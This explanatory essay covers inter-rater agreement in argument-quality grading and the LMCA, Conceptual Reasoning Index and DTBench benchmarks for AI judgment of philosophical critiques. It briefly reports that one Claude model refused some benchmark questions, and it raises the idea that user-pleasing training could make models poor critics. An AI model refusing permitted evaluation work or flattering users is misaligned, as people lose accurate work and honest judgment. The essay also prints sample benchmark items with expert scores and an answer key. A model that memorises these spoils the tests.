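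The averages are more useful. Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten ratings into two groups of five and calculated a score from each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.41 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts if we treat the kappa of 0.12 as the reliability of one worker. For all ten workers, the formula predicts a reliability of about 0.58. Even a system that perfectly predicted people's average opinion of each argument would then correlate with these scores at no more than about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. This matters because AI researchers keep reusing such collections. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 earlier datasets on argumentation to test language models.

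Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had about 3,900 online workers compare 16,927 pairs of arguments from debate websites, with five workers judging each pair. They used pairs because they thought scores for single arguments would depend too much on the reader's prejudices. They did not report the agreement statistics kappa or alpha, since experts dispute whether these suit crowd work. In their pilot study, the best-ranked worker for each pair chose the estimated right answer 93.5% of the time. This is a weak check, because a program had estimated both the answers and the workers' ranks from the same votes.

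They also tested whether the comparisons were consistent. If A is more convincing than B, and B is more convincing than C, A should be more convincing than C. On each topic, about 400 comparisons had a clear winner, and the researchers had to discard about 35 of them to remove all contradictions. Toledo and colleagues found no contradiction in 96.2% of 892 sets of three arguments. This shows that the majority's preferences form something close to a ranking, although coin tosses would avoid a contradiction 75% of the time.

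In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues split argument quality into three main dimensions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion. It is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue, for example by answering likely objections. Their scheme also includes 11 narrower dimensions and an overall grade, making 15 in all.

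Seven of the researchers tried the scheme on 20 online comments, and their alpha was 0.22 or lower on every dimension. After they discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, three people rated 304 arguments from 1 to 3. Even for the two who agreed most on each dimension, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. At least two of the three gave the same score 87.5% to 98% of the time, but this would happen 78% of the time if all three chose scores at random.

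### Debates

Debate judges have to follow longer arguments and weigh them against an opponent's. Researchers often use several volunteers or online workers to judge each debate. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used existing ratings of 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long. For each speech, 15 online workers had said on a five-point scale whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of workers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. But most pairs had few speeches in common, so the researchers also used the average of each speech's 15 ratings as a more robust standard.

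*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched the language model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. For each debate, five independent raters who did not know who the debaters were chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score.

A win rate of 51.2% can't come from counting 100 debates, so it was presumably calculated from individual votes (256 out of 500). Its precision depends on how much the five raters agreed. If their votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If all five always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 votes and the margin would be about 10 points. Either way, the model was roughly level with its opponents overall. The individual rankings are less certain, because each person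 debated the model only five times on average.

For a thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) and a trained collaborator independently scored 200 contributions to debates in the UK House of Commons. Their agreement was 0.94 on respect for social groups and 0.78 on how well speakers justified their claims. It was lowest, at 0.48, on how well speakers dealt with opposing arguments, which is the dimension closest to philosophical criticism. These figures use Gwet's AC1, which often gives higher values than kappa when most contributions get the same score, so they aren't directly comparable with the kappas above.

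### Why graders disagree

A careless grader will also disagree with himself. Asking him to grade the same work again later can reveal this. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that takes less work: looking for contradictions in one person's pairwise preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A careful person can also contradict himself this way if he changes criteria, for example by comparing A with B on evidence and B with C on clarity. Written reasons help to tell these cases apart. Habernal and Gurevych required a short reason for every choice and rejected 1,161 of roughly 85,000 judgments because the workers had copied their reasons, written nonsense or argued for their own opinions.

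Careful graders may also understand the text differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes an argument that one rater considered very weak because they missed its irony, while another thought the irony made it highly effective. Graders could likewise interpret an ambiguous word such as "possible" differently in a critique of a philosophical position.

Graders who understand a text the same way may still have different standards. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' collection, three raters read an argument for banning plastic water bottles and scored its effectiveness 3, 1 and 2. The rater who gave 1 was also stricter on several other dimensions. If one rater is always one point stricter than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match, and a test builder can correct for the difference. The schools of thought that Diederich and colleagues found are harder to correct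 for, because members of different schools prefer different essays.

Graders can give similar scores and still have a low agreement figure. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated explanations written by language models from 0 to 10. Alpha for coherence was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, yet their scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, and 92% were within one point of each other. Nearly all the explanations got similar scores, so even small differences between the raters were large compared with the differences between explanations. The raters broadly agreed about overall quality, but their scores would be almost useless for deciding which explanation was best.

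Some recent projects examine disagreements between graders to find their causes. When the experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues gave very different grades, they discussed why. An expert who had overlooked a possible interpretation could add a new rating, but the original stayed on record. Liu concluded that the low agreement on opposing arguments was mainly a problem with the rubric. The rubric gives one point for mentioning an opposing position without a substantive reply and two for engaging with the reasons behind it, and coders can easily disagree about which score a brief reply should get. A group of four language models agreed with Liu to the same degree as the human collaborator did (0.48), which fits this explanation.

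If graders still disagree after they have clarified the text and the rubric, the disagreement may be part of the result. Suppose half of a panel values a critique for raising a new problem and the other half dismisses it for lack of rigour. Its average grade would look like that of a critique everyone considers mediocre. If test builders publish the individual grades, readers can see the difference.

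### Choices that change agreement

Splitting a grade into dimensions doesn't necessarily make people agree more. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' data, agreement (measured by alpha) was higher for overall quality than for any separate dimension. Raters may agree that an argument has a fault but disagree about which dimension it belongs under. For example, two of Cooper and colleagues' experts each gave 0.35 overall to a critique of approval voting (which lets people vote for several candidates). One scored its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while the other gave 0.34 and 0.94.

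Grading dimensions separately can still be useful. Belluzzo and colleagues found that the language model generally outscored people on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but only matched them on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality. A single grade would have hidden this difference. The dimensions need to be distinct, however. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' collection, cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness each correlated with overall quality at more than 0.8, so raters may often have recorded one general impression several times.

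Pairwise comparison removes the need for a scale, so strict and lenient graders can agree. In Toledo and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.42 for pairs and 0.10 for single arguments, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from comparing. The researchers had mostly chosen pairs whose scores already differed by at least 0.2. They also removed workers who disagreed too often with the others about which argument was better, a filter they had not applied to the quality ratings of single arguments.

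Two arguments are harder to compare when they are closer in quality. When Gretz and colleagues checked their scores against new pairwise judgments, the higher-scoring argument won 66% of the time if the scores differed by 0.25 or less, and 90% if they differed by 0.50 to 0.75. A test of expert-level critiques would contain many close pairs, so its builder should expect results nearer 66%. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with 30 critiques making 435 pairs (30 × 29/2). Comparisons alone can't show whether any of the critiques is good, because one of two terrible critiques still wins.

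Crowd workers are cheap enough to have many of them rate each argument, but their average rating can differ from what specialists think. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, agreement between crowd workers and experts (measured by alpha) was 0.53 on arguments from question-and-answer forums but 0.21 on those from debate forums. Adding crowd workers would make their average more stable, but not necessarily closer to the experts' judgment. Specialists aren't always necessary, though. On one essay-writing task, newly trained raters' scores were about as reliable as those of 16 raters with extensive experience. But essay scoring has established rubrics to train people on, and a good rubric for philosophical critiques is harder to write.

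Discussion could improve agreement by exposing misreadings, but it may not have helped Wachsmuth and colleagues' raters at all. Their alphas were at most 0.22 before the discussion and as high as 0.51 after it, but the first figure covers all seven raters and the second only the two who agreed best. Before the discussion, the three who agreed best on each dimension had already reached between 0.23 and 0.60. In *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two researchers adapted the same scheme to discussions of how easy software is to use, and another researcher then applied it to 61 of them, with an average kappa of 0.77. Agreement may have been higher because the definitions were adapted to one kind of text, although close colleagues also tend to interpret a rubric in the same way.

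Test builders who want graders to discuss the arguments should collect independent grades first. *DebateBench* (2025) tests language models against human scores from 32 debates in the British Parliamentary format. Judges in this format usually confer before ranking the teams, so a unanimous ranking may reflect shared judgment or one confident judge's influence.

### When graders share a bias

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each rater's errors are independent of the others'. If raters share a bias, it counts as agreement, and adding more raters won't remove it.

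Suppose that 20% of the variation in one rater's grades comes from the real quality of the arguments, 15% from how polished the prose is, and 65% from that rater's own errors. Suppose also that polish impresses all raters equally and is unrelated to quality. Two raters' grades would then correlate at 0.35 (0.20 + 0.15). Averaging eight raters' grades cuts the variation from errors to an eighth, from 0.65 to about 0.08, and raises the reliability to 0.35/0.43, or about 0.81, as in the table above. But quality accounts for only 0.20/0.43, or about 46%, of the variation in the averages. With an unlimited number of raters, reliability would be perfect and quality would still account for only 57% (0.20/0.35).

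Removing graders who disagree with the majority can raise kappa, a measure of agreement, while making the test less valid. If most graders reward polished writing and a few judge the argument itself, those few will agree least with the others, so they will be the ones removed.

Philosophers can also share biases. If everyone on a panel had read the version of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's rescue problem about people dying, they would have agreed fairly well, largely because of the wording. A test builder can check for a bias towards polish, as for effects of wording and order, by giving some graders a polished critique and others a plainer version of it, then comparing the average grades.

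## Testing AI by how it rates critiques

Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests how well AI models judge arguments. Each item consists of a position, a critique meant to refute it, and the scores that one or more experts gave the critique. A model rates the critique without seeing those scores, and does well if its ratings match the experts'. The test is useful only if the experts agree with each other much more than essay readers and journal referees usually do.

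In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues described a version of the test with 951 critiques. It scored models by their errors in ordering the critiques, so lower scores were better. The version they used in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques and scores models by correlation, so higher scores are better. Scores from the two versions can't be compared.

### Judging an argument in context

The project depends on the idea that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that an argument is easier to judge when the reader knows what it responds to and what others have said about the subject.

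In one of their harder cases, for example, the position is that selecting an embryo so that the child will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The baby is worse off for being deafened, but the child from the selected embryo would otherwise never have existed. Many people find such views compelling at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The position doesn't mention those objections, so the raters had to decide how far to take them into account. They tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on where it lay. If the position had discussed the objections, the raters would have known how much to assume.

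A second assumption is that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. The evidence offered is that people normally construct and consider arguments when they want to answer a philosophical question. That is weak support, since a common method can still be a poor one. A model might also rate single critiques well but combine them badly when it has to give a verdict, and LMCA tests only how well it rates them.

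### Collecting and rating the critiques

The 2025 version has 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. The researchers adapted 168 of them from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of the text of another 68, and 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework. The positions range from a line or two to whole essays.

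Language models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them all, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, deservedly or not, and made the final selection by hand. This makes the test harder than a random sample would be, at least for models similar to the judges.

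Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored 946 of the critiques. Five other people scored between 25 and 211 each. Raters could not see where a critique came from, except in some early sessions, and they did not see one another's scores until they had given their own. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality: how much the attacked claims matter to the position
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
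- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall: how good it is, all things considered

The rubric defines centrality and strength in terms of belief. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a probability of 75%. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the probability of X, from 50% to 25%, has a strength of 1/2. It lowers the probability of Z by a sixth, to 62.5%. The overall score starts from this sixth, which is the product of centrality and strength. A rater then adjusts it for other qualities,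 so insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a complete refutation with many errors and a lot of waffle might get only 0.5.

Several rules in the rubric deal with things that often impress readers. A critique of dualism isn't rated stronger for reporting that most philosophers reject dualism. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness rating but usually leaves its strength rating unchanged. If a position is ambiguous, the rater mainly considers the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique also gets little credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already have considered, such as the bare remark that a policy might have disadvantages.

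Cooper discussed large differences with the other raters, and she also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This is an efficient way to find slips, but it can't find mistakes she shares with the models. It could also have pulled the human standard towards the models' ratings, although in a smaller trial she felt that having their judgments added little to the benefit of checking again.

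### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position concerns the is/ought gap, the idea that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. It offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises appear to be descriptive. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three people rated this critique, and so did Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

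| Dimension | Three people | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique fails because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The word "ought" appears inside the belief, and reporting a belief doesn't commit anyone to it. "Bertie believes that the Earth is flat" can be true whatever shape the Earth is, and premise 1 could likewise be true even if nobody had any moral obligations.

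Opus 4's answer included the distinction it needed. It described premise 1 as grammatically descriptive, but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". It called this a well-known fallacy and praised the critique as devastating. The model and the people disagreed about whether the objection was right, but they agreed completely on four of the seven dimensions, including centrality, because the objection would destroy the argument if it were right.

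Another critique in the dataset is directed at premise 2. Its reasoning is that if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a claim about what people ought to do. The same three people gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 overall. The two critiques have the same first sentence and the same verdict on the argument, so a judge has to follow the reasoning to tell them apart.

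Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

### Turning ratings into a score

Scoring a model by how far its ratings are from the experts' rewards cautious ratings near the average. The average overall score in the dataset is a little above 0.3, and only a few of the leading models in 2025 had a lower mean squared error than a program that always answered with that average.

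The researchers therefore used what they call the weighted pairwise ranking error. It takes two critiques of the same position and compares the order in which the model and the expert put them. If H is the expert's overall score for the critique she prefers, and L her score for the other, then

- loss = 0 if the model also prefers the first critique
- loss = H − L if the model prefers the second
- loss = (H − L)/2 if the model rates them equally

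The losses are averaged over all pairs for a position, then over positions. Weighting by H − L means a model loses very little for reversing two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43, when her preference between them may be noise.

Cooper gave the Aunt Dahlia critiques 0.00 and 1.00, so the largest possible loss for this pair is 1.00. Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. Its loss would be 1.00 if it gave the good one 0.85, and 0.50 if it gave it 0.9. If it gave the good one 0.95, its loss would be zero, even though its rating of the bad one was far too high.

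Adding more critiques can reveal the mistake. Suppose the model gives the good critique 0.95, and a third critique gets 0.30 from Cooper and 0.5 from the model. The model then orders two of the three pairs correctly but scores the worthless critique above the third, for a loss of 0.30 on that pair and an average of 0.10 over all three.

A second measure, which the researchers call the custom weighted loss, looks at the size of the errors directly. For critiques that the expert finds reasonably clear, it is

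loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's. If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, only clarity and overall count, half each. On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on centrality × strength and by 1.0 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 on the whole dataset.

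### Results in 2025

The ranking test used 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest loss.

| Judge | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings put half the pairs in the wrong order, so their loss should be about half the average gap between two critiques, which implies an average gap of around 0.35. GPT-5's loss of 0.080 is about 23% of that gap, compared with 50% for random ratings. The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, and some small models did no better than chance.

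Newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues had thought stronger models might do worse. Companies train models to please their users, which might make them poor critics, and safety training might discourage them from questioning accepted ideas. Stronger models would probably do better on a good test of conceptual reasoning, but they would also do better on a test of general ability.

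### How closely the experts agreed

To interpret GPT-5's score, we need to know how well a person would do. Three of the other raters had each scored at least 100 critiques, so the researchers could evaluate them the same way as the models, by measuring their custom weighted loss against Cooper's first ratings.

| Second rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
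| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three were 0.045 to 0.069 closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. The margins of error range from 0.016 to 0.033, so the advantage is clear for Oesterheld and less certain for Kastner. People were better judges by this standard, but not by much, and the researchers concluded that the top models were getting close to expert performance.

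They also ran a more careful trial with 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden 23. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the trial, though the others usually did. After rating the critiques independently, the group discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only for a reason, never just because others disagreed.

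The researchers compared each person's ratings with the group's final average. The raters' losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss against the same average was 0.169.

This comparison favours the people, because the average includes each person's final ratings but not GPT-5's. The final figures also partly reflect hours of conversation among colleagues, so the initial figures are a better guide to how well independent experts agree. On the critiques that all six people rated, the least typical rater had an initial loss of 0.149, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.153.

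In the trial, Cooper also rechecked most of her own scores before any discussion, and her loss (the difference from the group's eventual judgment) fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. Most critiques in the dataset have only Cooper's rating, so the quality of the standard depends a good deal on how many of them she has rechecked.

### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the large differences between raters in the trial came from how they read the texts. Two raters might understand a position differently, or disagree about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some large differences on correctness arose only because raters misjudged by eye what proportion of the claims were true, and these were easy to settle.

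Discussion brought every pair of raters to within 0.3 of each other on nearly all the critiques with large disagreements. That is a loose standard, because the average gap between two critiques of the same position is only about 0.35, so two raters who differ by 0.3 could easily rank those critiques in opposite orders. When strength scores fell between about 0.2 and 0.8, the raters occasionally couldn't find a concrete reason for a difference under 0.3.

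Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters simply continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the position that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. It compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk, yet the position implies that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The score depends mainly on how absurd the implication seems, which further argument may not change.

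The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households with compensation. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone proposing this presumably knows that relocating households restricts their choices, so one rater may see nothing new in the objection while another thinks it identifies the proposal's main fault.

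Both of these cases involve values or intuitions, where problems also appeared in the experiments on philosophers. Differences over conclusions caused far fewer problems than differences over interpretation. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This directly supports the idea behind LMCA, though it is only one case.

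### Clues in the writing style

A model might match the experts' ratings without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that critiques written by language models are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. A model could score well just by learning to tell the two kinds apart. Hiding the source from the raters doesn't solve this, because they could often recognise a machine's prose anyway and the difference in quality is real.

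The ranking error compares only critiques of the same position, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a position has one critique by a researcher and two by a model, style alone may be enough to identify the best one. The researchers could rewrite all the critiques in a uniform style and see how much the models' scores drop. The Aunt Dahlia pair is a good example of an item where style offers almost no clues.

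Ranking critiques within each position also wastes data. Only 279 of the 442 positions had more than one rated critique, and in many of those, all the critiques were bad. Positions with only bad critiques are little use for testing whether a model can recognise a good argument, and the small differences among those critiques add noise.

Raters also have difficulty with critiques by language models, because some make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then continue in a way that suggests the model didn't understand it. A generous rater gives credit for the point, while a strict one interprets it in light of the rest of the critique. The researchers suggest using positions whose refutation has to be spelled out at length, because a sophisticated argument is harder to read into a vague critique.

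### Whether one research circle can represent the field

All the figures on agreement come from six people with similar interests. Four of them wrote the paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and by 2026 all four worked together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They share a rubric and have discussed many of the critiques with one another. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld, though the raters still disagreed about its main conclusion.

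Close colleagues may agree because they are all good judges or because they have learned to judge in the same way. The scores for the second Aunt Dahlia critique may reflect a shared bias. Three people gave it a strength of 1.00, which means it completely refutes what it attacks. But a philosopher who has worked on the is/ought gap might well defend the argument by replying that premise 2 doesn't oblige anyone to do anything unless Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about obligations. On this view, premise 2 isn't clearly a moral claim, and the critique should score below 1.00.

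The choice of raters matters most when a critique challenges a contentious view that the whole position depends on, such as the view that God exists. Raters then have to take a side to score the critique's strength. Under the rubric, they are supposed to consider what other people would find intuitive as well as their own reactions, but Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions influenced the scores and that other raters might have produced different results.

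The rubric's instruction to read positions fairly literally is also open to dispute. If someone claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, a critique that the first system elects more extremists gets a centrality of 0, because the person never claimed that the system was better overall. Reading literally makes scoring more consistent, but many philosophers would regard the critique as relevant to the debate.

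Philosophers with no connection to the group could settle much of this by using the rubric to rate the 52 trial critiques. If their ratings came as close to the final average as the original raters' first ratings did, the standard would be shared beyond the group. If they agreed with each other but not with the original raters, LMCA would be measuring how well a model matches one school of thought.

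### The 2026 version and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The researchers had planned to have more critiques rated twice, and the number of ratings beyond the first for each critique rose from about 500 to about 680. But the number of critiques grew faster, so the average number of ratings per critique fell from 1.53 to 1.46.

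Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the new score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores differences of scale, so a model that gave every critique exactly half the experts' score would get 100. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation also uses positions with only one critique, because it compares all the critiques in the dataset at once. But this also means a model can more easily gain from clues such as style, by recognising that one kind of critique tends to be worse than another across all subjects.

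Cooper and colleagues estimated the ceiling, about 85, from the agreement between raters. In the standard model of testing, a perfect judge's correlation with noisy ratings is the square root of their reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. Averaging the ratings of about five typical essay readers or journal referees, each with a reliability of 0.35, would give about the same reliability. The detailed rubric and the time spent on each critique probably explain part of this high reliability, but so does the wide range of quality in the dataset.

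LMCA makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in the same month:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent, and DTBench tests reasoning about decision theory. On each scale, random guessing scores 0. A perfect test-taker could score close to 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench but only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest possible index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

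On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1), about 17 points below the ceiling. The best scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, so another model will probably beat that score soon. The researchers expected leading models to start approaching the ceiling in about a year.

The weights are a judgment about what matters, and other choices would be defensible. The best models already get nearly all the points available on DTBench, so the differences between them come mostly from LMCA and ACCoRD. The researchers plan to add new tests, drop those that become too easy and perhaps change the weights, so an index score from 2027 may not be comparable with 73.6.

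One result suggests that the index measures something beyond general ability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, but Opus 5 scored higher on this one. Gemini 3.6 Flash similarly led Google's models on many benchmarks but not on the index. The Fable 5 result is less clear because the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused a question.

Anthropic collaborated on the index, and two of its six authors work there, so it would be useful for someone else to confirm that an Anthropic model leads. The 2025 results don't suggest favouritism, since two OpenAI models came first. Outsiders have to request access to LMCA, which makes the critiques less likely to end up in models' training data but also makes the ratings harder to check.

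Some outsiders use LMCA. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models to avoid gambling with money and other resources, and used LMCA to look for side effects. They found conceptual reasoning largely unchanged. Flaws in the experts' standard matter less for this purpose, because each model's scores are compared before and after training. But a test can detect damage only in a model that scored clearly above chance before training, and several small models in the 2025 results did not.

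### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. It had no clear effect on how well they rated critiques when Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in 2025, each pair with one version that used extended reasoning and one that didn't. The reasoning version had a lower ranking error in six pairs, a higher one in three and the same in one. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell slightly with reasoning, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. No difference was larger than 0.015, which is within the margin of error for a single model.

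The researchers' best guess is that companies train extended reasoning mainly on problems with answers that a computer can check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. A simpler explanation is that a few paragraphs of reasoning may be enough to rate a short critique. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning before giving a score. Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia fits either explanation, since the model wrote several paragraphs of analysis and had the right distinction available.

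The 2026 results can't show whether this has changed, because the researchers ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort. Scores have risen a lot since the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, but models have also improved in other ways since then. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the best models without extended reasoning only 6. Companies have put much of their effort into reasoning models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. To do that, someone would have to run a current model such as Opus 5 on the same critiques at several levels of effort, including one at which it gives only a number.

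## Questions with checkable answers and tests of consistency

LMCA depends on expert ratings. A test builder can avoid them by asking questions close to philosophy that have right answers, or by checking whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. Cooper and colleagues use the first method in DTBench and the second in ACCoRD, the other two parts of their index.

### Newcomb's problem

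DTBench is about choices that someone else can predict. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000, and may take both or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already guessed what the player will do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

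Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so the theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can bring about. The million is either in the box by now or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so this theory recommends both. In the terms of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), maximising expected utility conflicts with dominance, the principle of choosing whatever does better in every possible situation.

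Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes another theory but says not everyone can be expected to accept it, because the disagreements in the field are so deep.

The problem is less far-fetched for AI systems than for people. As Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two AI agents may run on the same language model, so each one's decision is good evidence of what the other will do.

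### Questions about theories and questions about choices

Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of DTBench's 537 questions by hand. Oesterheld and colleagues published an earlier dataset on Newcomb-like problems in 2024. DTBench has 407 capability questions, which have right answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. The following invented pair shows the difference.

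> A predictor that is right 99% of the time has filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem.
>
> Capability question: Which choice does causal decision theory recommend? (A) The opaque box only (B) Both boxes
>
> Attitude question: Which choice would you make? (A) The opaque box only (B) Both boxes

The answer to the capability question is B, which follows from the definition of the theory. People who would take one box should still answer B, just as an atheist can correctly say what a religion requires. To mark the attitude question, an examiner would have to know which theory is right.

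Capability questions can be hard without being debatable. For example, a question might ask how reliable the predictor must be before evidential decision theory recommends one box. If it is right with probability p, one box is better when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which is true for any p above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough.

Epoch AI reports that random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions, so a typical question probably has only two or three options. Emery Cooper, LMCA's main rater, independently checked every answer. One expert's check is more reliable here than on LMCA, because Cooper could work through the derivation instead of comparing impressions. But two colleagues could still share a disputed reading of a theory.

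The Smoking Lesion is a case where this could happen. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Many of its defenders deny this, arguing that once a person has noticed the desire, smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion. An answer key derived from definitions is therefore reliable only where experts agree about what the definitions imply. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about an Anthropic model, one of the researchers who built the decision theory questions said they had included very few such problems because of this disagreement, and had not assumed that the theory recommends abstaining.

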